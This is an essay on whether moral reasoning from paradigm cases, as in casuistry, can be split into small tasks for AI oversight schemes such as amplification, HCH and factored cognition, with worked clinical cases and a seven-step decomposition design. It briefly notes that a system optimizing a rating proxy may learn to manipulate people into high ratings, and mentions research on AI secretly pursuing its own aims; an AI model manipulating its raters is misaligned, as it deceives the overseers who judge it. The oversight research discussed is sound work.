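# Casuistry and whether moral reasoning from paradigm cases can be divided into small tasks

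## Whether reasoning from cases can be divided into small tasks

Casuistry settles a new moral question by comparing it with cases whose verdict people already accept. Suppose Ana has borrowed Ben's car, and on Sunday afternoon he asks for the keys back. Almost everyone would agree that she should hand them over. Now suppose Ben asks at midnight, drunk, outside a bar. In both cases the car belongs to Ben, Ana said she would return it, and he wants it now. But most people would immediately notice that Ben is drunk in the second case, so Ana should keep the keys until morning. The cases also differ in many other ways that nobody would think to mention, such as the day of the week and the weather.

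She makes the comparison in a second or two, with the whole situation in front of her. It is much less clear whether a dozen people could make it for her if each saw only one fragment of the situation. The question has some practical importance because one family of proposals for supervising AI systems relies on splitting hard judgments, including some moral ones, into such fragments.

The Sunday request is a paradigm case, meaning a case with a settled moral verdict against which other cases are compared. It illustrates the maxim "return what you borrow", a maxim being a short rule of thumb with exceptions. A relevant similarity between two cases is one that bears on whether they deserve the same verdict (Ben's ownership of the car, for example, but not its colour). A distinction is a difference that may justify a different verdict, as Ben's drunkenness does. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin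 revived this old method of reasoning from cases in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), and it has since been used mainly in medical ethics.

### Amplification, HCH and factored cognition

The proposals for AI begin with a difficulty in training. Developers improve a system by scoring what it does, and for many tasks a person supplies the score. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) pointed to tasks such as making economic policy, where no single person can take in enough to judge whether the system did well. Developers then tend to use a proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system that strongly optimizes the proxy may learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

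The remedy Christiano and colleagues proposed was amplification, in which a limited reasoner gets better answers by passing subquestions to copies of itself or to assistants and combining their replies. A human expert, H, receives a question. She writes a subquestion, gives it to an AI assistant, X, and reads the reply. After a fixed number of these exchanges, she answers the original question. The expert and assistant together are called $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. The assistant then trains on the finished questions and answers, so that it learns to produce on its own the answers the expert needed help to reach, and the expert starts again with the better assistant. At first X replies at random, so the expert gets no useful help. Later X can handle simple questions, which lets the expert take on slightly harder ones, and X then learns to answer those too.

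HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH", is the idealised version. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a blog post first published in 2016, describes a man named Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and the result is a tree of people. Christiano proposed HCH as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. One problem, raised in the comments, is that if Hugh forwards every question unchanged, the tree grows for ever and answers nothing. Each copy therefore has to pass down something easier than what it received.

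No one knows how much such a tree could do. A commenter asked about a tree with ten levels of people, where each person has one day to think and can delegate ten questions, which comes to about 1.1 billion days of work. paulfchristiano thought this was roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

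Both ideas rest on the hypothesis of factored cognition, that hard thinking can be broken down into small, mostly independent tasks. The non-profit Ought spent several years testing the hypothesis in a research programme of the same name. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine what a person can work out in 15 minutes with a computer, and then to add up to 100 assistants, each a fast copy of that person with 15 minutes of their own. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. The question is then which problems, if any, would stay out of reach if every assistant had 100 assistants in turn.

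A worker is a person or model that answers one subquestion. Each one sees the subquestion, any extract that comes with it, and the replies to any further questions the worker asks. The worker cannot see the rest of the tree, including the purpose of the original question and the answers that other workers are giving at the same level.

This restriction on what each worker sees is deliberate. Ought wanted to turn deliberation into data from which a machine could learn, and the only concrete way it knew to do this was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts. When someone thinks about a thick file for a week, much of her thinking goes unrecorded. Length is another reason. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. Answering requires an understanding of the whole document, but they hoped that a person might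 be able to split the question without reading all of it. The restriction is also meant to improve security, because a long input has room for a misleading argument that corrupts one worker and spreads from there, and designers can check a small set of possible inputs far more thoroughly than a large one.

Dividing reasoning into small tasks also helps people supervise it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer distinguishes process-based systems, in which people supervise the individual steps of reasoning, from outcome-based ones, in which they supervise only the final result. Process-based supervision requires small, legible steps. A more practical reason applies to current language models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports that models working through a long problem in one unbroken context accumulate interference from their own earlier steps. As a remedy, it considers isolating subtasks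 and giving each a fresh context.

None of this shows that people can divide the questions they care about. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five toy algorithmic tasks, using a hand-written program in place of the expert. The system learned the tasks almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. They say these experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

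### The particularist objection and the casuist's hope

Moral judgment enters these trees even when the original question looks technical. In the longest example from Christiano and colleagues, the question is which of two designs for a public transit system is better. Assistants compare the designs' usefulness and costs and search for risks, and each of these tasks divides further. Someone must then decide how to weigh one benefit against another and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues call these value judgments and hope that the assistant will learn them along with everything else. If such judgments resist division, some tasks in the tree can't be split up, however many assistants are available.

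Particularism gives a reason to doubt that reasoning from cases can be divided into small tasks. It is the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on general moral principles; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* describes it as seeking neither generalisations nor a system. A supervisor can use a principle to decide what to ask. If Ana ought to return borrowed things unless doing so would cause harm, one worker can check whether she borrowed the keys and another whether returning them would cause harm. Without principles, there may be no fixed list of subquestions to assign.

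In Ana's case, for example, the list could reasonably include "Is the owner drunk?", but how the answer bears on returning the keys depends on why he wants them. Suppose Ben has a taxi waiting on a freezing night and wants the keys only to get his coat out of the car. His being drunk is then no reason to withhold them, and if anything is a reason to hand them over quickly. A supervisor could add "What does he want the keys for?", but the next case would depend on some other question. Jonathan Dancy's arguments for particularism go much further than this.

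Amplification does not require a fixed list of questions, since the expert writes new subquestions for each question that arrives. A supervisor could even delegate the choice of what to ask. But whoever writes the questions for Ana's case has to notice that Ben's purpose is worth asking about, and it is unclear how much of the case a person must see to notice that. Christiano and colleagues could hope that a glance at the structure of the hundred-page document would be enough, but a moral case may have no outline to look at.

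Casuistry seems to offer a way to divide moral reasoning into small tasks without a list of principles. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, recounts that principles were the shared framework of biomedical ethics in the 1970s and early 1980s, until critics began to attack the whole approach in the mid-1980s and proposed alternatives, including a revived casuistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places various strains of casuistry at the strongly particularist end of the methods that bioethicists use. Casuistry thus reaches verdicts without a system of principles, and it appears to consist of many small comparisons. For example, a stranger could decide in a minute whether a drunk owner asking for his keys is more like a sober owner asking or more like a child asking. If comparisons of that size can replace principles, the lack of a list need not matter,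 because a supervisor could hand out pairs of cases and collect the answers.

A weak point in this division is that somebody has to choose the pairs and decide which likenesses count, and those choices may draw on the whole case at once. Jonsen wrote in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* (1991) that the casuist's judgment rests on how circumstances and maxims appear "in the morphology of the case itself", as well as on comparison with other cases. A worker who has only one fragment of a case may be unable to see this morphology, or overall shape.

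### Three tests of decomposability

For the purposes of amplification, a judgment is decomposable if it passes three tests: each question fits in a short context, each answer holds without the other answers, and a simple rule combines the answers into the verdict. With a looser definition of a part, almost any judgment could be called decomposable.

One of the toy tasks from Christiano and colleagues passes all of them. A function assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits, and the task is to sum the values over all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star stands for either digit. The supervisor fills the first star with 0 and asks one worker for that sum, fills it with 1 and asks another, and adds the two replies. Each worker needs only a pattern and a way to look up values. Neither sum depends on the other worker's reply, and the rule for combining them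 is addition.

Moral cases are harder to divide. How short the context must be is unsettled. Ought's thought experiment allowed 15 minutes, while *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* treats the best size for a language model's subtask as an open question, with current practice based on rules of thumb. But a generous limit makes the test worthless. If the supervisor has to attach the full story of the evening to ask whether Ben's drunkenness matters, the worker has received the whole case, and the supervisor has delegated the judgment without dividing it.

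The tasks may not be independent, because one answer can change the meaning of another. One worker can settle alone whether Ben is drunk, but whether his drunkenness counts against returning the keys depends on what another worker finds out about the coat. Several answers can also be wrong for the same reason. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes ten research papers, each offering evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. If the papers are treated as independent, the risk looks small, but if they all rest on one assumption, the true risk is much higher. Similarly, ten workers might compare Ben's request with ten different paradigm cases while all relying on a summary that leaves out his drinking. They would agree with one another, but their agreement would be very weak evidence that they were right.

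Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) reports an experiment that used a simple recombination rule. Each participant saw a single step of an argument about a film review, and the procedure accepted the claim only if the participants' judgments rated every step as likely valid. A casuist's version might give the new case the paradigm's verdict unless some worker reports a distinction. In amplification proper, the expert needs no such rule because she reads the replies and uses her own judgment. That is a strength of the scheme, but it also makes the scheme poor evidence of decomposability. If three workers report that Ben owns the car, that he is drunk and that he is cold, and the expert then decides what to do by picturing the entire scene, she is still doing the hard part of the task, undivided, at the top of the tree. How people sort out conflicting considerations is one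 of the central questions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, and anyone writing a recombination rule has to answer it in advance.

These tests ask for more than amplification does. Christiano and colleagues required only that collaboration help at all, and they were content with ten agents that did ten per cent better than one. They also accepted that solving the pieces of a problem independently can be much less efficient than treating it whole. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider division useful as long as people can judge each subtask more reliably than the main task. They doubt that current schemes can cope with correlated answers, and they expect experts to keep disagreeing about some subtasks. A moral judgment could therefore fail one of these tests and still benefit from being split, but somebody would have to see the whole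 case. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents another route to oversight, intended for tasks that do not break up easily. Specialists say which answers are wrong within their own fields, and nobody has to certify the right one.

Most of the evidence on whether case comparison can be divided into small tasks comes from people who were studying other questions. Casuists' accounts of their own method show which steps they believe they take, but not whether someone else could do one of those steps in isolation. A detailed division of labour is better evidence of this, because writing the workers' questions soon reveals where a worker would need to know the whole case. Philosophical arguments bear mainly on whether the tasks are independent. They can establish that a feature's relevance may change from case to case, but not how often it does in the cases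 people actually face.

Bioethics offers real dilemmas and a record of how people chose the paradigm and worded the description, but no controlled comparison between divided and undivided judgment. Formal models of case-based reasoning, many of them from law, are most useful for showing how to recombine the results of small tasks. They state the rule exactly, and a program can apply it once somebody has recorded each case as a list of features. Experiments with people test real workers who each see only part of the material, though a result about film reviews should be applied to moral cases with some caution. With language models, experimenters can easily vary how much each worker sees while holding everything else fixed. But the models cannot provide a standard of correctness, so the result of any such experiment depends on whose moral verdicts the experimenters chose as the right answers.

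## How casuists reason from paradigm cases

### From the confessional to the clinic

Casuists settled cases for centuries before anyone explained their method. *Something Completely Different*, an essay on ethics and rhetoric, recounts how Augustine and Aquinas argued about whether a hungry man may steal food. Casuistry reached its height between 1556 and 1656. Many casuists of that century were Jesuits, and much of their work served priests who heard confessions. A priest had to decide how grave a sin was and what penance it deserved, often while the sinner waited.

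The authorities frequently disagreed about a case, and many casuists dealt with this by adopting probabilism. They called an opinion "probable" if a reputable theologian supported it, and a person could act on a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion was more probable. If nine theologians said that a merchant had to return the interest on a loan and one reputable theologian said he didn't, the merchant could keep it. Probabilism is in effect a very lenient rule for recombining opinions, because a merchant who asks enough theologians will usually find one who agrees with him.

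The French mathematician and religious writer Blaise Pascal attacked the casuists in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), accusing priests of using casuistry to go easy on wealthy donors, who could confess a sin, repeat it the next day, make a generous gift and confess again. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned sixty-five propositions, most of them from casuists' writings. Viscount Bolingbroke complained in the 1730s that casuistry "destroys, by distinctions and exceptions, all morality", and the word became an insult. *The New Casuistry* (Tremblay, 1999) quotes a 1945 reference work that still gives "quibbling" as part of the word's meaning.

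Jonsen and Toulmin replied in *The Abuse of Casuistry* that the method was sound and the fault lay in its abuse. They came to casuistry through their work on a US commission on research with human subjects. James Gaffney, who reviewed the book, thought its best historical sections were those on how casuists modified moral views about usury, equivocation and killing to avenge an insult.

Their reply does not fully answer the complaint. Any two cases differ in some way, so a casuist who already wants a particular verdict can look for a distinction that supports it. To rule this out, casuists would need a way to tell good distinctions from merely convenient ones.

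### The steps of the method

Braunack-Mayer (2001) explains in *Casuistry as bioethical method* that Jonsen and Toulmin had to infer the classical casuists' method from the casuists' practice. Jonsen put the steps into some kind of order in later articles.

A casuist starts from a paradigm case, which Jonsen defined as one with clear circumstances, an unambiguous maxim and rebuttals that almost any observer would find weak. Ben asking for his car on Sunday afternoon clearly qualifies. Other paradigms get their standing from public argument. The classical casuists read and criticised one another constantly, so their paradigms had survived a long debate, and Jonsen thought famous medical cases could now serve as paradigms in the same way. One of his examples was the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, an unconscious young woman whose father went to court to have her ventilator removed.

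The maxim is a cut-down version of a broader principle. Respect for autonomy, for instance, might become "persons have a right to take their own risks". A hard case usually contains at least two conflicting maxims. When Ben asks for his keys at midnight, "return what you borrow" conflicts with something like "don't help a drunk man drive".

The circumstances are the time, the place, the people and what they are doing, and they determine how strongly each maxim applies. If Ben's car has a flat battery, the maxim about drunk driving hardly applies.

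The casuist then orders cases by their distance from the paradigm. For Ana, the cases might be a sober owner, one who has had a glass of wine, one who is unsteady on his feet, and one who can't find the car door. The paradigm's verdict applies to the early cases almost without argument. In later cases the rebuttals get stronger, until at some point the verdict changes.

A series like this can lead people astray. Suppose that a man may kill an attacker to save his own life. It seems a small step to let him kill to save his hand, then his fortune, and then his honour. Someone who compared each case only with its neighbour could end up permitting a killing over a slap. The casuist therefore has to keep comparing new cases with the paradigm.

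The next step is to weigh the arguments and opinions on each side. In a passage quoted in *Casuistry* (Tallmon, 2001), Jonsen and Toulmin compare these to the strands of a rope rather than the links of a chain. Ought's experiment with film reviews tested a chain, in which every step had to hold. With a rope, one weak argument need not ruin the verdict, but somebody has to judge how strongly the remaining arguments support it.

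The verdict is an opinion about whether an obligation exists and how strong it is. Casuists claim only what Tremblay calls "probable certitude" for it, which is enough confidence to act on but not a proof. In Ana's case, the verdict is that she has quite a strong obligation to keep the keys, though she could hand them over if a sober friend of Ben's turned up to drive him home.

Braunack-Mayer points out that Jonsen began with the paradigm in some articles and with the topic in others. Jonsen also suspected that "methodology" was too formal a word for what casuists do. The order matters if the work is divided, because a worker who doesn't yet have the paradigm has to guess which circumstances to look for.

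### Morphology, taxonomy and kinetics

Jonsen's 1991 article on method describes the same reasoning in three terms, which he took mainly from the sciences. One of them, morphology, refers to the structure of a case. A case has maxims at its centre and circumstances around them, and the casuist begins by working out how these fit together.

Some parts of this structure recur in every case of a given kind. Jonsen called them topics, a term from ancient rhetoric for the standard headings under which a speaker looks for arguments. Every medical case has a diagnosis, for example, although the diagnosis varies. Questions under the different topics eventually converge on the point that needs deciding, which the rhetoricians called the issue. In Ana's case the issue is probably whether Ben is going to drive. Someone who investigated only who owned the car and what Ana had promised would never reach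 it.

Taxonomy is the place of a case in a series. Jonsen's example concerns forgoing life support. The series starts with a patient who is dead by brain criteria, since no one has to treat a dead body. Patients in a persistent vegetative state come next, followed by patients with diminished mental capacity. People agree about the first case and disagree more about later ones. The casuist uses a case's position to judge how much argument it would take to overturn the presumption in favour of the paradigm's verdict. Other casuists compare a case with two or more paradigms at once.

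Kinetics concerns how one case shifts the judgment of another. In Tallmon's account, the paradigm passes some of its certainty to the cases near it, as a moving billiard ball passes its motion to the ball it hits. Jonsen also used the term for a change in the paradigms themselves, when new circumstances turn a marginal case into a standard for others. If one of Ana's friends had given a drunk man his keys last month and the man had killed a cyclist, that case might become the first one people in their town thought of.

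This second kind of movement is a problem for workers who compare cases separately. Ten workers with the same fixed list of paradigms could work independently, but if one worker's case ought to become a paradigm, the other nine are using an outdated list.

### The four topics of clinical ethics

Jonsen complained that moral philosophers, faced with a perplexed person, act like a tour leader who points at the Louvre and tells everyone to go in and look around. A casuist, he wrote in a passage that Tremblay quotes, can offer "a plan that will route you through". *Clinical Ethics* (1982), a handbook for doctors that he wrote with the physician Mark Siegler and the lawyer William Winslade, had already provided such a plan. It sorted the facts of a case under four topics, which teachers of medical ethics now hand out as a chart with four boxes.

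Medical indications cover the diagnosis, the outlook and the goals of treatment. The chart in *"4 Box" Approach to Complicated Clinical Ethical Questions* (2021), from USUHS, the US military's medical school, includes questions about whether the problem is acute, reversible or terminal. Patient preferences cover what the patient wants, whether she has understood the risks and benefits, and who should decide if she can't. Quality of life means the patient's life as she experiences it. Contextual features cover nearly everything else, and Stanford University's version of the chart includes family, money, religion, the law and conflicts of interest.

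Tallmon describes a decision that shows how much filling in a box can depend on who does it. A man with a terminal heart condition was on a ventilator that bothered him so much that doctors kept him heavily sedated. His wife had to choose between prolonging his life in that state and giving him a few days to talk to his family. She chose the few days because "he's not really living, he's just existing". A question about quality of life might well have prompted that thought, but answering it required someone who knew him.

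The four topics are the closest thing in the modern casuists' writing to a set of tasks for separate workers. The University of Washington's *Summary of Methodology* compares them to the routine history and physical examination that medical students learn, and recommends going through them in the same order every time. A nurse could presumably cover one topic and a social worker another.

Some of the answers depend on one another, though. On the USUHS chart, a patient's capacity to decide determines whether the next question is what she wants now or what she said she wanted earlier. It also determines how much her present wishes count. The chart has no rule for combining the answers. The University of Washington gives no topic more weight than the others, while Jonsen, according to Tallmon, thought that the topics' relevance varied with the case. In both versions, the clinician has to combine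 the four boxes herself.

The boxes still rely partly on principles. The University of Washington's *The Four Box Model* (2017) matches medical indications with the duties to do good and avoid harm, and patient preferences with respect for autonomy. These principles help a clinician notice relevant details, but she doesn't deduce the verdict from them.

It is hard to tell from the literature how well the chart works. In *The "four quadrants" approach to clinical ethics case analysis*, Sokol reports searching for academic papers that demonstrated the method on a case and finding only one. The handbook was then in its sixth edition.

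### An example: parents who refuse treatment

Parents sometimes refuse a treatment that doctors think their child needs. A casuist might start with the case of Cheryl Labrenz, who was about a week old in April 1951 when her parents refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Antibodies were destroying her red blood cells, and her count had dropped to 1.95 million (about 5 million is normal). Two doctors were certain she would die without a transfusion. A third gave her a slim chance of living, probably with brain damage. One of the doctors said the transfusion was no more hazardous than taking an aspirin.

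A court in Illinois appointed a guardian, who consented, and her health improved greatly. The state's highest court upheld the decision in *People ex rel. Wallace v. Labrenz* (1952). Here the maxim "protect a child's life" outweighs "parents decide for their children", and the rebuttals are weak enough for the case to serve as a paradigm. Courts have since gone further for some emergencies. *Health Law* (2003) describes a ruling that doctors need no court order to override the parents when a child who is not terminally ill urgently needs life-sustaining treatment.

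The case at the other end of the line is a child whose cancer has come back after two courses of chemotherapy. A third course would make him very ill and has perhaps one chance in fifty of giving him a few more months. Most people would let his parents refuse it.

Pamela Hamilton's case falls somewhere between these. The facts come from *State, Department of Human Services v. Hamilton* (1983), a Tennessee Court of Appeals decision. Pamela was 12 when doctors discovered Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, during treatment for a broken thigh bone. Her father, a lay minister in a church that forbade medicine, refused chemotherapy and radiation.

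The medical indications were serious but uncertain. Without treatment, Pamela would die painfully within six to nine months. With treatment, her doctor put the chance of long-term remission at 25 to 50 per cent if the cancer had not reached her spine, and at less than 25 per cent if it had. The bone scan was unclear. The trial judge concluded that the cancer had not spread to her spine, but the appeal judges found too little evidence for that. Treatment had at least an 80 per cent chance of bringing temporary improvement and pain relief.

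As for her preferences, her father said "She does not want it", and the judges held that she was too young to decide. Both the treatment, which causes sickness and hair loss, and the untreated tumour would harm her quality of life. The contextual features were the family's faith and a state law that counts a child as neglected if a parent refuses necessary medical care.

| Case | Without treatment | With treatment | Verdict |
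|---|---|---|---|
| Labrenz, 1952 | Almost certain death, or brain damage | Almost certain success at very little risk | Treat |
| Hamilton, 1983 | Painful death in six to nine months | Remission at 25–50%, or under 25% if the cancer had spread; pain relief at 80% or more | Treat |
| Imagined relapse | Death within months | A 2% chance of a few more months, with severe side effects | Parents may refuse |

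Pamela differed from the Labrenz baby in three ways: her treatment was much less likely to work, it was much harder to bear, and she was old enough to have a view. Judges already recognised the first two differences. The Illinois court had set aside earlier cases about dangerous operations as irrelevant to a safe transfusion, which suggests that a dangerous treatment might have led to a different result.

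Pamela's case is close to the imagined relapse in its chance of remission, but differs in the prospect of pain relief. In the relapse case the parents refuse treatment to spare their child suffering, whereas refusing it for Pamela would probably have meant more suffering, even if she would eventually have died of the cancer either way. The side effects therefore count for less against treatment than in the relapse case. The judges also relied on her pain when they ordered treatment. A casuist could reasonably agree with them, though less firmly than in the transfusion case, and would have to reconsider if the chance of relief fell.

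Both sides had cited settled cases in court. The father cited *Saikewicz*, in which a patient who could not decide for himself did not have to undergo chemotherapy. The judges rejected the comparison because all the doctors in *Saikewicz* had advised against the treatment. This distinction is rather shallow, since it rests on the doctors' conclusion and leaves out the features of the patient that led them to it.

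The state's cases included a mother charged with neglect for relying on prayer to heal her son's arthritic knee. If prayer is no defence when a child risks a bad knee, it may seem even less of one when the child risks death. This is a fortiori reasoning, which gives a new case the verdict of a settled one because the grounds for that verdict are at least as strong in the new case. It works only if no other difference between the cases favours the opposite verdict, and chemotherapy is probably much harder on a child than treatment for a knee.

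Legal cases are convenient to argue from because judges have to publish their reasons. But a legal ruling is not a moral verdict. The Tennessee judges had a statute to apply, and Tremblay notes that casuists are free to abandon a precedent they think mistaken.

The facts also kept changing. When the father asked a justice of the state's Supreme Court to delay treatment, Pamela's doctor testified that the tumour had spread to her hip and she would live only three more months without immediate treatment, according to the news report *Treatment of girl ordered*. The justice refused the delay, and the full court later declined to hear the appeal, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Tennessee minister loses medical-treatment appeal* reported. A worker who had only the trial court's summary would by then have been comparing cases using outdated facts.

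Even a matching diagnosis can mislead when comparing cases. Bioethics Today's *When Parents Disagree With the Doctor* includes Parker Jensen, a boy in Utah whose doctors diagnosed Ewing's sarcoma in 2003 and prescribed chemotherapy. Sorting by disease would group his case with Pamela's, but surgeons had already removed the tumour from his mouth, so his parents were refusing something quite different.

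### What the casuists left to practical wisdom

Modern casuists have written down many of the questions but left most of the answers to judgment. A clinician uses the four topics to decide which facts to collect. Once she has them, she can turn to a second list in the University of Washington's summary: where the conflict lies, what this is a case of, whether there is a paradigm, and whether the present case is similar or different "in ethically significant ways". A supervisor could give each of these questions to a different worker, but the last is the question of relevant similarity, and the list includes no procedure for answering it.

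Tallmon does not regard this as an omission. He calls saying which considerations are relevant "an act of phronesis", Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. In his view, people also use practical wisdom to apply past experience to a new case and to decide which issues matter most. Jonsen likewise described casuistic reasoning as "above all" prudential, a matter of appreciating how paradigm, maxim and circumstances bear on one another. Neither offers much help in detecting a convenient distinction like the one drawn by Pascal's casuist, beyond saying that a wise person would recognise it.

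The choice of paradigm may be especially hard to delegate. Miller, writing in a law journal, calls a paradigm "a kind of gestalt for viewing a moral case". A gestalt is a pattern that people take in as a whole. Someone who thinks of the Labrenz baby will see Pamela as a child whom the state must rescue, while someone who thinks of *Saikewicz* may see her as a patient who should be spared a miserable treatment, and as a result they will notice different facts.

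Tremblay adds that casuists have little patience with "thin" descriptions, and that even sophisticated hypothetical cases usually lack enough detail. He wants law students to learn judgment from real clients. If he is right, a worker with one paragraph about Pamela is poorly placed to judge her case, though an experienced lawyer may need less of the story than a student does.

Some evidence suggests that people often reason from cases without a paradigm. In 1993, Braunack-Mayer interviewed 15 general practitioners in South Australia about ethical problems they had faced, and could use 13 of the interviews. The doctors compared their problems with stories from their own careers, which she considers a homespun form of casuistry, but they often had no clear paradigm case for the comparison. They were volunteers describing their reasoning after the event, so the study can't show how they made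 their decisions. It does suggest that a supervisor who asked ordinary doctors for the relevant paradigm might get a story from their careers instead.

According to the University of Washington's fairly optimistic summary, clinicians who work through both lists can usually identify the best course of action. For those who still can't, the next step is often a formal ethics consultation.

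## How a case comparison could be split among many workers

A hospital deciding whether Pamela Hamilton's parents could refuse her chemotherapy might ask a hundred people to spend a few minutes each on the case. The best way to divide the work among them probably has seven steps, which follow the casuists' own method fairly closely. The design was assembled for this report from published proposals, mostly for other kinds of decision, and nobody appears to have tried the whole design on a moral case. But if a step is hard to divide even in a design meant to make division easy, it will probably be hard to divide in any other.

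### Seven steps for Pamela Hamilton's case

| Step | Question | What the worker sees | Form of the answer | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the case | Which facts bear on the parents' refusal? | The whole file | One paragraph | 1 |
| 2. Retrieve paradigms | Which three settled cases are most like this one? | The paragraph and a list of short case summaries | Three names | 1 |
| 3. Check features | Would treatment probably relieve pain in both cases? | One feature and a sentence or two about each case | Both, one of them, or neither | 30 |
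| 4. List similarities and differences | How do these two cases compare? | The ten answers about this pair and both descriptions | Two lists | 3 |
| 5. Test relevance | Does this difference matter? | One difference and the moral question | Favours treatment, favours refusal, or irrelevant | 12 |
| 6. Judge each pair | Should Pamela's case get this paradigm's verdict? | The two lists, with the answers about relevance | Applies or doesn't apply | 3 |
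| 7. Settle between rivals | Which paradigm should decide the case? | The three judgments | A verdict, with a degree of confidence | 1 |

With ten features, three paradigms and four differences for each pair of cases, the total comes to 51 calls.

Someone first has to read the file and write the summary that everyone else will rely on. A supervisor could split this job by the four topics of clinical ethics, giving the medical notes to a nurse and the family's history to a social worker. But nobody knows yet which facts will matter. A busy nurse might well leave Pamela's pain relief out of a summary about survival, because it matters mainly in the comparison with the imagined relapse, which nobody has mentioned yet. The supervisor can send whoever wrote the summary back to the file once the paradigm cases are available, but then one person is reading everything with the comparison in mind,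 which is close to what a casuist working alone does.

Retrieval is easier to hand over. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) proposed using a language model to turn each case's text into a list of numbers, and treating cases whose numbers are close as similar. Their cases were Reddit comments and other social media posts. A search for cases similar to Pamela's would probably return that of Parker Jensen, who had the same diagnosis but whose tumour had already been removed. With more luck, the search would return the Labrenz transfusion, the imagined relapse and *Saikewicz*.

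The feature checks suit separate workers best. Checking ten features against three paradigms takes thirty short checks, none of which depends on the result of another. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, came closest to building this part of the design. They assigned a separate language-model agent to each past case. Each agent received the new case as a list of factors, meaning recurring features that a case either has or lacks. It checked whether those factors covered its own case and, if so, reported which of them its case contained. A formal rule then combined the reports. No agent had access to another agent's case.

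The system was tested on invented credit-card applications with up to ten factors. It beat a single prompt containing all the cases only when the new application had many factors. This is modest support for dividing the work, and the test favored the system because the right answer was defined as whatever the formal rule would produce from perfect reports.

Recording a feature as present or absent also leaves out its degree. The feature "treatment will probably bring lasting remission" is absent both for Pamela, whose chance was 50 per cent at best, and for the child in the relapse, whose chance of even a few more months was 2 per cent. A supervisor could separate the two cases by setting the threshold at 10 per cent, but only after deciding that the difference between those chances matters.

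Sorting the answers into similarities and differences is clerical, and a program could do most of it. The worker's main job at this step is to catch any difference missing from the list of ten, so she also gets both descriptions.

The relevance questions are harder to divide than the feature checks. For example, a worker might be asked, "Treatment would probably relieve Pamela's pain, but not the other child's. Does that matter?" A worker who saw only this would presumably say that it favours treatment a little. She couldn't tell that it undermines the main argument for following the relapse case, which was that refusal spares the child suffering. To see this, she would need to know why the other parents refused, how Pamela would die without treatment, and how sick the drugs would make her, which together make up most of the case.

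For each pair, Chen and Zhang asked only for a label, "precedent" or "doesn't apply", without reasons. "Doesn't apply" leaves the verdict open. Even if *Saikewicz* doesn't apply to Pamela, it doesn't follow that she must have treatment.

The last step is trivial if only one paradigm remains, but if the Labrenz baby and the relapse both remain, someone has to choose between a rescue and a refusal. Going with the majority of paradigms would be risky, since a search might return two refusals and one rescue just because the library contained more refusals.

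Some evidence favours a mechanical rule. When Chen and Zhang let the chosen precedents determine the decision, the results matched the groups' own judgments better than decisions based on written guidelines did. In four of the five groups, the improvement was 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models. When deciders reviewed the precedents and then chose freely, the improvement was not significant. However, each human participant had the whole comment and all the retrieved cases on one screen, so the experiment supports reasoning from cases more than dividing the work.

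Describing the case, judging relevance and choosing between paradigms are the steps most likely to require a worker to see the whole case. They account for only 14 of the 51 calls, so a supervisor could divide most of the calls among workers without dividing most of the difficulty.

### How errors add up

If a verdict depends on ten steps, and workers get each one right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten are right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent. For all 51 calls, it is about 7 per cent. This is the most pessimistic way to count. Casuists treat their arguments as strands of a rope, which can hold even if one strand fails, so a mistake about the family's church might not change the verdict. But a mistake in the description affects every later step.

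Voting helps a great deal if the voters err independently. When five workers answer each question and the majority wins, the chance of a right answer is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.95^{k}\,0.05^{5-k}\approx 0.9988.$$

The chance that ten such steps all succeed is about 99 per cent. The chance that all 51 succeed is about 94 per cent, and running them takes 255 calls.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this idea much further. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks, which takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or slightly over a million. For each move, the system made fresh calls to a small language model, which saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It kept asking until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability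 $p$, and all the wrong calls agree on one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

At 95 per cent reliability and a lead of three votes, this is more than 99.9 per cent. The system made every move correctly.

The conditions were favorable, though, because the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps in advance. Their method also works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step, and it counts two votes as agreeing only if they are identical. A supervisor can count votes for "irrelevant" but can't easily count thoughtful paragraphs. The system also discarded replies that were too long because they tended to come from a confused model, whereas a long reply to a question about relevance may show that the worker has understood the problem. Checking whether a treatment relieves pain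 is a bit like moving a disk, but nobody has a strategy to supply for judging relevance.

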